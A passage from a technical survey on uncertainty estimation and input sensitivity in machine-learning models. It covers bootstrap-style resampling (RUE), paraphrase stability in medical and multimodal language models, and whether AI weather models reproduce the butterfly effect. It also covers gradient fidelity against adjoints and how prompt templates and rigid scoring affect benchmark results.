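| Indoor | 60% | 69% | 70% | 85% |
| Street | 42% | 53% | 65% | 71% |
| Aerial | 65% | 67% | 47% | 24% |

On street photographs, flips did worse than guessing at finding errors, so the wrong pixels tended to be the more stable ones. One possible cause is an error in the scale of the whole scene, which a flip would not reveal. Over 40% of the pixels were wrong by the 1.25 standard, but fewer than 4% were off by a factor of more than about 1.56, as one would expect if many depths were too large or too small by a similar proportion. Another possible cause is that Landgraf and colleagues also turned the photographs upside down. Turning a photograph upside down matters less for aerial views, where flips did better than the partial ensemble.

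Learned variance did best on indoor and street scenes and added almost nothing to the running time, while image flips tripled it. Learned variance did poorly on aerial scenes, probably because their much larger distances inflated the loss used to train it.

### Resampling the training data

A prediction depends on the particular examples used in training, and perturbing the input doesn't show how much. *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (Schulam and Saria, 2019) estimates this dependence with a method based on the bootstrap. The ordinary bootstrap draws n examples at random from the n training examples, allowing repeats, and retrains the model on them. After many rounds, the spread of the predictions for one fixed input measures epistemic uncertainty.

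Retraining a network many times is expensive. Schulam and Saria's method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), replaces each round of retraining with an approximation:

new weights = θ − H⁻¹ Σ (wᵢ − 1)gᵢ.

Here θ is the list of trained weights, and wᵢ is the number of times example i appears in the new sample. The gradient gᵢ shows how that example's loss changes as the weights change. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the total loss, and measures how sharply the loss curves around θ. The weights move little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the training data determine them well in those directions.

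Suppose a model ignores its input and always predicts the same number θ. It trains on the outcomes 1, 2 and 6, with the loss ½(y − θ)² for each. The best θ is 3, the gradients there are 2, 1 and −3, and H is 3. If the new sample is 2, 6 and 6, the first example is left out and the third counts twice. Removing the first gradient and adding the third again changes the sum by −2 − 3 = −5, so the formula gives a new θ of 3 + 5/3, or about 4.67, which is exactly the average of 2, 6 and 6. For a neural network, the formula is only approximate, because the curvature changes as the weights move.

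Perturbing this model's input would give a variance of zero, but resampling its training data shows that the prediction is very uncertain. Conversely, the classifier sigmoid(4x − 2) is sensitive to changes in x near 0.5, but if its coefficients were fitted to millions of examples, resampling those examples would hardly change its predictions.

For large training sets, RUE's variance at an input is approximately the sum, over all training examples, of the squared error on each example multiplied by its similarity to the input. Similarity here is a squared inner product much like the one in Bayesian regression. Uncertainty is therefore high when the model fits similar examples badly. But the formula gives zero uncertainty everywhere for a network that fits its training data perfectly, even if it had only a few examples. And if every training label has the same bias, every resampled training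 set has it too, so the variance doesn't reveal it.

Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight small datasets with a network of 50 hidden units. For most datasets and error sizes, it detected large errors better than three other methods that work on already trained models. On power-plant data, though, no method's AUROC reached 0.56, and random guessing would score 0.5. Deep ensembles had better predictive distributions on all eight datasets, but their scores came from an earlier paper, so the training conditions may have differed. RUE is also hard to scale, since the Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. Schulam and Saria suggest approximations but leave testing them to future work.

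### Rephrasing a question

For a language model, the user can rephrase a question and see whether the answer changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, did this with MedGemma, a medical model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Each of 861 questions had about five paraphrases. At least one paraphrase changed the answer for 74% of the questions, but only 21.3% of the model's answers were wrong. Using instability alone to detect errors would therefore have raised false alarms on more than half of all the questions, because the model answered them correctly but changed its answer for some paraphrase.

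After fine-tuning, paraphrases changed only 13% of the answers, and accuracy rose to 91.4%. The entropy of the model's original yes-or-no probabilities predicted which answers would change with an AUROC of 0.82, which means much of this information was available without rephrasing. Entropy also detected errors better than an ensemble of five fine-tuned versions on X-rays from a different source than the training images (AUROC 0.86 versus 0.75), but the ensemble did better on X-rays from the training source.

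Stability could be misleading here too. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, output "yes" for about 90% of the questions before fine-tuning. Its answers rarely changed, but they were of little clinical use.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose flagging answers that are unstable but confident. Their score is the average change in the answer probabilities under small edits, minus a constant times the entropy of the original answer. They use this score in a theorem to bound the worst-case error, but the proof replaces the largest change with the average, which is smaller. If nine rephrasings have no effect and a tenth changes the probabilities by 0.5, the average is only 0.05, so the bound does not follow. The proof also reverses an inequality in the entropy term. The score is therefore best treated as an unproven diagnostic. Hiremath and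 Hiremath acknowledge that it does not flag a confident answer that stays the same when the question's meaning changes.

Rephrasing a question also has to detect errors better than repeating it, which takes less work and can also change the answer because the model chooses words partly at random. Semantic entropy measures this variation by grouping the repeated answers by meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers share one meaning and the other three share another, the entropy is about 0.61 nats. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero, even if they are wrong.

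Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared the two approaches on 12 models that answer questions about images. Semantic entropy with ten repeated answers detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.71, as did a method that perturbed the image and the question. Asking the model whether its own answer was true also scored 0.71, with less than a fifth of the computation. A refined version of semantic entropy did slightly better, at 0.74.

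Seifi and colleagues also calculated what share of questions a model could answer if no more than 20% of its answers were allowed to be wrong. The best single method let the model answer 46% on average, while a perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones would have let it answer about 76%. They attribute the gap to confident wrong answers.

Rephrasing questions also has practical limits. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that using six versions of each question took 23 to 83 times as long as asking once, partly because another model had to write the paraphrases. Some questions can't be rephrased usefully. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), which introduces another paraphrase-based method, left out purely mathematical expressions and questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

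A stability test also needs to check that the model responds to real evidence. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), new evidence moved a language model's probabilities in the expected direction, and ordinary paraphrases had little effect. But presenting the same evidence in a different order could also change the probabilities.

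## AI weather forecasts when the starting state is slightly wrong

A small change in today's weather should change a model's forecast, and by more for each day ahead, because the atmosphere amplifies small differences. This differs from question answering, where paraphrasing the question should leave the answer the same. Weather is an unusually strict test because physics-based models provide a separate estimate of how fast errors should grow.

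An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts its state a fixed time later, usually 6 to 24 hours. The state consists of variables such as temperature, wind and humidity at every point of a global grid. To forecast further ahead, the model runs again on its own output, so a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 runs. Most of these models were trained on ERA5, a record of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reconstructed by combining observations with a physics model.

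### Chaos and the butterfly effect

In ordinary chaos, small errors grow exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on their size. An error e that grows at a rate λ per day reaches a size E after

ln(E/e)/λ

days. If errors double every day, λ is 0.69, and an error of 1% reaches 100% in 6.6 days. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller adds ten days, and doing so again adds another ten. Better measurements could therefore extend forecasts indefinitely.

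Meteorologists use "the butterfly effect" here to mean that smaller errors grow faster. Suppose the error's last doubling before a forecast becomes useless takes six days, the one before it three days, the one before that a day and a half, and so on. The total, 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …, never exceeds 12 days, however small the initial error. In 1969, Edward Lorenz found a limit of this kind in a simplified model of turbulence, where even the largest weather patterns became unpredictable after about two weeks.

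Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe three stages in which tiny errors in the starting state grow. The errors first grow in thunderstorms and other areas where moist air rises, and can completely change the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Waves and outflowing air then spread them to larger areas. Finally, they grow within large weather systems, doubling about once a day. The starting errors in today's forecasts are so large that they skip to the final stage. By one estimate, the butterfly effect would dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their current size.

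### Covariance through repeated forecasts

The first-order rule from the battery example also works for repeated forecasts. If P is the covariance matrix of the current state and J is the Jacobian of one forecast step, the covariance matrix after that step is approximately JPJᵀ, which becomes P for the next step.

Suppose each step replaces a with 1.5a + b and b with 0.5b, and both variables start with a variance of 1 and no covariance. After one step, the variance of a is 1.5² + 1 = 3.25, the variance of b is 0.25, and their covariance is 0.5. After two steps, the variance of a is 1.5² × 3.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 9.06. The last term comes from the covariance that the first step created, so tracking only the variances would give 7.56. In a weather model, the slopes in J also change at every step because they depend on the current weather.

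*Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (Adams and Venturi, 2026) extends the rule to networks with uncertain weights. The network uses the same weights at every step, so errors in the state become correlated with errors in the weights. Suppose a model multiplies x by a weight θ at each step, x starts at exactly 1, and θ is 1 plus a small error with variance v. After ten steps, x is about 1 plus ten times the error, so its variance is about 100v. Treating the error at each step as independent would give only 10v. In a test on a chaotic system with 200 variables, leaving out these correlations made the estimated spread much too small, but storing them took about 48 gigabytes for just 100 starting points.

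Linearization also fails if the forecast is long enough. Adams and Venturi trained a network to imitate Lorenz's three-variable 1963 model of convection. Lorenz's model is chaotic, but it has no small scales and so no butterfly effect in the sense used here. Small errors in it grow at a rate of 0.902 per unit of time, so they increase a hundredfold in ln(100)/0.902 = 5.1 units. Updating a single covariance matrix first overestimated the variance and then became unstable after about 2 units. The true spread stops growing once the forecasts differ as much as randomly chosen states, but JPJᵀ can keep growing without limit.

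To address this, they followed 1,000 points, each with its own covariance matrix. Every 20 steps, they replaced the points with random draws from the resulting Gaussians and reset the matrices to zero. The results closely matched ordinary Monte Carlo sampling up to about 5 units. Resetting too often made the spread too small, and resetting too rarely brought the instability back.

Weather models are far too large for a full covariance matrix. The starting state for a coarse version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's model, contains about 10.8 million numbers, so the matrix would have more than 100 trillion entries. Forecasters instead run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that begin from slightly different starting states.

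### Almost identical starting states

Selz and Craig used such ensembles to test six AI models for the butterfly effect. They took five starting states from ECMWF for 26 June 2021, a date they chose because of strong thunderstorms over North America. The differences between these states represented the usual uncertainty about the current weather, and Selz and Craig shrank them to 0.1% of their original size. They ran each model for three days, then measured the spread of the forecasts by the variance of the wind about 9 km above the ground.

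The AI models were Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Microsoft's Aurora, NVIDIA's FourCastNet, and Google's GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that uses physical equations for large-scale air flow and a neural network for smaller processes. GenCast uses random numbers to generate its forecasts, so Selz and Craig used the same random numbers for all five ensemble members. For comparison, they ran ICON, a German physics-based model, at four resolutions. The finest had a grid spacing of 2.5 km and simulated thunderstorms directly.

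They checked six features of the butterfly effect. The AI runs fell into two groups, depending on whether the spread grew quickly at first:

| Feature | ICON | AI runs without fast growth | AI runs with fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of wind variance in 12 hours | about 100,000-fold at 2.5 km | slow, or a slight fall | from weak to fairly strong |
| Location of the spread | mainly where it rains | not tied to rain | not tied to rain |
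| Correlation with the spread pattern in ordinary forecasts | about 0.2 | above 0.5 | varies |
| Scale of the largest differences after 12 hours | shifts to the smallest scales the model resolves | shifts to larger scales | shifts somewhat to smaller scales |
| Share of growth from air flowing into or out of an area | over 50% | 30–40% | under 50% |
| Limit to prediction | 12–13 days | none | 15–17 days in the clearest cases |

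Forecast spread grew quickly in GraphCast and GenCast, but not in Pangu-Weather or Aurora. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, it grew quickly on a GPU, the type of chip that usually runs neural networks, but not on an ordinary CPU. GraphCast's spread was about five times smaller on a CPU than on a GPU.

The fast growth was therefore mostly numerical noise. AI models use lower numerical precision on GPUs, so rounding errors can be larger than the tiny perturbations to the starting state. Some GPU calculations also give slightly different results when repeated with identical inputs. The small-scale spread between forecasts stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level real weather differences would reach.

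To look for a limit to prediction, Selz and Craig ran 45-day forecasts with ten sizes of starting error, from the usual size down to 0.1% of it. They counted a forecast as useful until its spread reached 25% of the maximum. In ICON, reducing the errors to 10% of their usual size steadily lengthened the useful period, but further reductions helped less and less. The 2.5 km version of ICON needed too much computation to include. In the AI runs without fast growth, every reduction added time, as in ordinary chaos. But the useful period levelled off at about 15 days for GraphCast on a GPU, and at about 17 days for GraphCast on a CPU and NeuralGCM on a GPU. Since GraphCast's limit changed with the processor, it comes from the calculation rather than the atmosphere.

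These results come from a single starting date, and ICON is also a model. For everyday forecasts, the missing effect may not matter, because normal starting errors are a thousand times larger than those in the main test. After about two days, the spread also grew at a similar rate in the AI models and in ICON. Selz and Craig mention possible exceptions, such as heavy thunderstorms over a continent. But someone using Pangu-Weather to judge whether better observations could extend forecasts to a month would reach a far more hopeful conclusion than someone using ICON.

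### Coarse data and accurate forecasts

Selz and Craig attribute the models' weak response to tiny changes to the training data. Estimates of past weather contain errors about a thousand times larger than the perturbations in their test, so the models can't learn from these estimates how such tiny differences develop. Most of the models also learn by minimising their average error, which pushes them towards predicting the average of all the outcomes that fit an uncertain starting state. That average is almost the same for two almost identical starting states. By this argument, a weak response to tiny changes is the best the models can learn from this data.

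In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) also attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which they consider too coarse. ERA5 leaves out the smallest and fastest processes, and most AI models are trained on only one state every 6 to 24 hours. They argue that this coarseness also explains the models' surprising accuracy. A network can learn the average effect of thunderstorms on large weather systems without simulating any thunderstorms, so it has no thunderstorm errors that could spread.

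The experiments used Lorenz 96, a simple chaotic system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The slow variables represent large weather patterns and the fast ones represent small-scale processes. All the networks had the same architecture and were trained to minimise the same squared error. Some received only the slow variables and others received all 264, at intervals of 1, 5 or 10 steps of the program that solves the equations.

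The network trained on the coarsest data, only the slow variables at every tenth step, made accurate forecasts but showed no butterfly effect. Small errors in its slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate. In the network trained on complete data at every step, small errors grew about as fast as in the true system, but its forecast errors for the slow variables were about seven times as large as the first network's. Networks trained to minimise squared error could still show fast error growth, so that training goal is unlikely to be the main reason the butterfly effect was missing. Observation errors aren't needed to explain it either, because the Lorenz 96 data contained none.

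Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past. A network trained on ERA5 data at 24-hour intervals had useful skill 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Predicting the atmosphere's past should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase small differences, and tiny errors grow rapidly when those processes are run backwards. In the Lorenz 96 model, backward predictions worked with coarse data but became unstable with complete data, as they do when a computer solves the true equations backwards.

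A test on a real weather model used the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With 24-hour steps, the spread between forecasts grew slowly whatever the size of the starting error. With one-hour steps, small errors grew quickly, and smaller ones grew faster. The forecasts also became much worse. A common threshold for a useful forecast is a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from the usual weather for the time of year. Pangu-Weather stayed above this threshold for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days with one-hour steps.

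Hassanzadeh and colleagues ruled out numerical noise as the explanation for this result by using higher precision than many AI models do on GPUs and confirming that identical starting states gave identical forecasts. But they call the growth "butterfly-like" and don't claim that it is the real butterfly effect. The growth didn't always occur where it was raining, and the one-hour version produced more small-scale variation than is physically possible. Some of the growth near the poles came from unphysical instabilities, so they left those regions out of the main comparison.

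The number of steps may also contribute to the loss of accuracy. A nine-day forecast takes 9 runs with the 24-hour version and 216 with the one-hour version, and every run adds some error. The Lorenz 96 tests suggest that the missing fast variables also contributed to the fast growth, because networks given only the slow variables still behaved much like the coarse-data network when they used the shortest step.

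### Ensembles and noisy starting states

Some newer models use random numbers to generate many possible forecasts, called an ensemble, from the same starting state. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these models (GenCast, FourCastNet 3, an ensemble version of NeuralGCM, and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Each ensemble had 50 members and started on 26 June 2021, the same date as in Selz and Craig's test.

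In all four models, the largest differences between members moved to larger scales over time, as they should. At scales of about 4,000 km and above, the spread also grew realistically. But at about 400 km, NeuralGCM's spread started at less than a tenth of what it should have been and did not grow rapidly as expected. Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI models do poorly at reproducing the fast early growth of small errors. The evidence at 400 km comes mainly from NeuralGCM. The other three models started with about as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, whose spread was already at its maximum at that scale, so they had no room to show fast growth. A fairer test would start them with much less spread.

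The study also found that realistic amounts of energy at each scale don't guarantee realistic physics. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS had about the right amount of wind energy at different scales, but didn't move energy from small scales to large ones as expected. NeuralGCM reproduced this transfer but had too little energy at medium scales.

Large random errors in the starting state can have little effect on an AI forecast. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) added independent noise to every variable at every grid point, then forecast the 2018 hurricane's path for 84 hours, repeating this 30 times for each noise level. The predicted path stayed accurate with noise of up to 10% of each variable's standard deviation. Even at 50%, the predicted hurricane moved in roughly the right direction.

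However, the model underestimated the storm's strength at every noise level, including zero. When Lizerbram and colleagues replaced the whole starting state with random numbers, it still produced smooth, coherent weather maps after a few steps. This behaviour helps remove noise, but it is dangerous when the input is nonsense, because users can't tell that from the forecast. Unlike the noise in these tests, most real errors affect neighbouring places in similar ways. When the noise shifted a variable's average as well as scattering its values, the forecasts became meaningless within a few steps.

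### Finding a better starting state

Gradients offer a more precise way to study starting errors than random noise. They show how to change each number in the starting state to make the forecast more accurate. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, did this with GraphCast for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020:

1. Run a two-day forecast from the ERA5 starting state and measure its error against ERA5 at every six-hour step.
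2. Calculate the gradient of the total error with respect to every number in the starting state.
3. Change the starting state slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat up to 100 times.
4. Lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the improved state, until the forecast covers 14 days.

Adversarial attacks on image classifiers use much the same search, but to make the output worse. Lengthening the forecast gradually helps because the error of a long forecast depends on the starting state in a very complicated way, so it is hard to find a good solution all at once.

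The adjusted starting states reduced the mean squared error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% for every starting time. The average reduction is equivalent to a drop of about 63% in root-mean-square error. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and extended the search to 32 days. These forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed above the 0.6 correlation threshold for 27.5 days.

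The method shows that GraphCast can follow the actual weather for almost a month from a suitable starting state, but it can't produce real forecasts because it requires knowing the future weather. Vonich and Hakim took the result as evidence against the two-week limit. However, they define the limit as the time after which changing the starting state no longer reduces the error, while Selz and Craig measure how long small errors take to spoil a forecast. The version of GraphCast in this study also has a grid spacing of about 110 km, which is far too coarse to simulate the thunderstorms where the butterfly effect begins. GraphCast may therefore be predictable for longer than the atmosphere is.

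Vonich and Hakim also gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. The average reduction in its errors peaked at 21%, on the fourth day. If the adjustments had only corrected mistakes in ERA5, they should have helped both models by similar amounts. They helped GraphCast more, so some of them must have compensated for errors in GraphCast itself.

### Correcting the weather or the model

Suppose a quantity rises from 10 to 20 in a day, but a model multiplies its starting value by 1.8 and predicts 18. Raising either the starting value to 11.1 or the multiplier to 2 corrects the forecast. For the second day, the model predicts 36 with the higher starting value and 40 with the higher multiplier, so a true value of 40 would favor the higher multiplier. But a weather model has millions of adjustable numbers, so very different corrections can fit many days of weather almost equally well.

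Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested this directly. For 36 starting times in 2017, they adjusted GraphCast's starting state, a small correction to its weights, or both. As before, they used the actual weather as the target. The average reductions in error over ten days were:

| What they adjusted | Reduction in GraphCast's error |
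|---|---|
| Starting state | 79% |
| Weights | 76% |
| Starting state and weights | 80% |
| Weights, separately for each day | 87% |

Adjusting the starting state improves the forecast about as much as adjusting the model's weights, so a better forecast doesn't show which of them was wrong. When Vonich and Hakim adjusted both and varied how much of the correction went to each, the combined improvement hardly changed.

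They then used Pangu-Weather as a referee. At each step of the search, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. If it helped only GraphCast, they changed GraphCast's weights instead. The next table gives the average reduction in root-mean-square error for large-scale pressure patterns over ten days, using only the adjusted starting states:

| | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
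|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

The referee narrowed the gap between the models from 64 percentage points (calculated from unrounded values) to 10. It also made the starting states more useful to Pangu-Weather and less useful to GraphCast. Adding the changes to GraphCast's weights brought its improvement back up to 75%. This suggests that much of the original improvement was specific to GraphCast.

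It is still uncertain how much of the forecast error comes from the starting state and how much from the model. Both models were trained on ERA5, so they may share errors that comparing them can't reveal. Without the adjusted starting state, the changes to GraphCast's weights improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse by the fifth. The two corrections were tuned to each other, and perhaps to one particular stretch of weather.

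Vonich and Hakim now say these results raise doubts about their earlier interpretation of the 30-day forecasts. If the search has enough freedom to adjust the starting state, it may force the model to follow known weather without making that state more accurate. Comparing the adjusted states with observations not used in ERA5 would be a better test than comparing two AI models.

### Comparing learned gradients with true ones

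Even a very accurate model can have the wrong slopes. If the true relationship is f(x) = x and a network has learned x + 0.01 sin(100x), its predictions are never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between 0 and 2, while the true slope is always 1. Training only on forecast errors does little to prevent wrong slopes.

An adjoint is a program that calculates the true gradients of a physics-based simulation by working backwards from the forecast to the starting state. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used an adjoint to check four networks trained to simulate convection, the motion of a fluid heated from below. They calculated how the average temperature in a small region after 20 steps depended on the starting temperature and velocity everywhere. They compared each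 network's gradients with the adjoint's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Similarity to true gradients | Relative error of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

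All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% after 100 steps, but only IFactFormer-RB had gradients close to the true ones. A relative error above 1 in the gradient means that a gradient of zero everywhere would have been closer to the true one. Swin Transformer, the second-best forecaster, reproduced the gradients no better than the worst forecaster did.

The errors also affect uncertainty propagation. When Chen and colleagues made small changes to the starting state, each network's gradients correctly predicted how its own forecast would change, but the true simulation often changed differently. JPJᵀ calculated from such a network would therefore be a poor estimate of the fluid's uncertainty, even though it would be accurate for the network's own forecast. The same errors could affect data assimilation, which combines observations with a model to estimate the current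 weather. Some researchers already use neural networks for this in place of a purpose-built adjoint.

Most real forecasting problems have no trusted adjoint to compare a network's gradients against. Chen and colleagues used three other checks on a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The network's gradients were consistent across different El Niño events, correctly predicted the effects of larger changes to the input, and matched known early signs of El Niño. But a network with the wrong physics could pass the first two checks, and the third can only confirm relationships that scientists already know.

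In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculated true gradients for Lorenz's 1963 model directly from its equations. Their network explained 99.99% of the variation in the test data, but its gradients could be furthest from the true ones where its forecasts were best. One possible reason is that the system's states lie close to a thin, butterfly-shaped surface. The training data show how the system moves along this surface but contain very little information about what happens when a measurement error places the starting state off it.

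## Language models: how wording and formatting change answers

Language models sometimes change their answers when a question is paraphrased, and much smaller changes can also alter them. The only standard for a question in English is that a paraphrase should leave the answer the same, since there is no equivalent of the equations in Lorenz's 1963 model, which give the correct slope at every point.

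Test questions usually reach a model inside a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout around each question. One template might list the options as A, B, C and D and end with "Answer:", while another numbers them and ends with "Your response:". In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that they found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. In 2024, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the scores and which models ranked highest.

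### Measuring prompt sensitivity

Researchers measure prompt sensitivity in several ways, and the results can disagree. Suppose a model answers four questions under four templates:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | wrong | right | right | right |
| Question 2 | right | wrong | right | right |
| Question 3 | right | right | wrong | right |
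| Question 4 | right | right | right | wrong |

The oldest measure is the spread in accuracy across templates, either the gap between the best and worst or the standard deviation. Here the model gets 75% with every template, so the spread is zero.

Per-question consistency gives the opposite impression, because no question has the same result under all four templates. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores this inconsistency as the share of template pairs for which one answer is right and the other wrong, averaged over the questions. Each question above has six pairs, three of which disagree, so the score is 0.5. Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model robust if its score is below 0.1.

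A third measure is the change in log probability. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, its natural logarithm falls by 0.41. This measure registers changes too small to alter the chosen answer, but it can also make trivial changes look large. A drop from 0.02 to 0.002 lowers the logarithm by 2.3, although the model almost certainly answers incorrectly in both cases.

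Someone choosing between models may care only about their order. For this, researchers use Spearman's rank correlation between the models' scores under two templates:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two neighbours out of four models swap places, ρ is 0.8, and if the whole order reverses, it is −1.

### How rigid scoring exaggerates the problem

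A template can lower a model's score without making its answers worse. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each, and scored the answers in two ways.

Traditional scoring uses fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, the rule ignores the model's written answer and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. But one of the 12 templates asks for an answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", so the probabilities of the option letters at that point may not show which one it would choose. For questions about stories, the rule counts matching words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". In both cases the model responds correctly, and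 the error is in the scoring.

The alternative is to use another language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and decides whether the two answers match. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the fixed rule, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Models' rankings also became more consistent:

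| Benchmark | Models compared | Rank correlation, fixed rules | Rank correlation, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the judge made almost no difference, because the fixed rule already checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. Fixed rules are therefore a problem only when they are poorly designed. On GPQA Diamond, the ranking remained unstable even with the judge. That benchmark has only 198 questions, so models with similar scores can easily change places.

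Two checks make it unlikely that a lenient judge hid real differences between templates. Replacing the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge. The judge also agreed closely with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 overall (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Agreement was weakest on the questions about stories, at 0.67.

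The judge also reduced the standard deviation for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023, from 0.14 to 0.02, so the improvement isn't due only to newer models. But Hua and colleagues did not repeat the 2023 formatting experiments, so it is still unclear how much of the 76-point gap was due to scoring.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

The same study also found evidence of real sensitivity. Three students checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers came from Gemma-2 for three benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others. Only 73% of the 300 questions had the same result, right or wrong, under every template. The share was highest for short factual questions, at 88%, and lowest for GPQA Diamond, at 52%.

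Templates had little effect on the average score, but for about one question in four, at least one template changed the result. The choice of template can therefore matter to someone who asks a single question, although Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as showing that templates have little effect on correctness.

Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge show how a model's overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its individual answers change. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was only 0.005, but 14% of the questions that the students checked were right under some templates and wrong under others. If 140 questions on a 1,000-question test depended on the template, and each had an independent 50% chance of being right under any one template, the number of right answers would have a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25) = 5.9, or 0.006 as a share of the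 test. A spread as small as Gemma-2's is therefore expected if many answers changed and the changes cancelled out.

The 73% figure probably overstates the instability somewhat. Each question has 12 labels, so if 1% of the labels were wrong, about 11% of the questions whose true results were all the same would appear to have mixed results. Taking the majority vote of three students reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. The MATH templates also came with different worked examples, so more than the wording changed.

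Sadrieh measured how much of the instability a comparison of average scores would miss. The thesis trained four language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 datasets that weren't in the training data. For each dataset, it compares two gaps:

- the gap between the best and worst template for each question, averaged over the questions
- the gap between the templates with the best and worst average scores

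The interaction fraction is 1 − (second gap / first gap). If individual scores vary by 0.50 on average but the template averages differ by 0.23, the fraction is 1 − 0.23/0.50 = 54%. In the four-question example, the gaps are 1 and 0, so the fraction is 100%. If the model instead failed every question under template 4 and none under the others, both gaps would be 1 and the fraction would be 0%.

On average over all datasets and models, 54% of the variation in individual answers came from particular combinations of template and question, rather than from templates that were good or bad for every question. The share was 41% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 66% for the smallest one. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, because a few of its templates did badly on most questions.

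The interaction fraction is a ratio of ranges, not a true division of variance, so a single odd result can raise it considerably. With 15 templates, a question with 14 right answers has the same range as one with eight, but only a quarter of the variance. The scores also come from a rule that counts overlapping words, so scoring may account for some of the variation. When Sadrieh instead checked which possible answer each model assigned the highest probability, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank for every model.

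### A bound on the change in log probability

Prompt sensitivity may occur because models represent equivalent prompts very differently. A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the network then computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state in the final layer. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) applies the first-order approximation from the battery example to these hidden states.

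Let Δh be the difference between the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, and let g be the gradient of the correct answer's log probability with respect to the hidden state. To first order, the change in log probability is the inner product of g and Δh. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|change in log probability| ≤ length of g × length of Δh.

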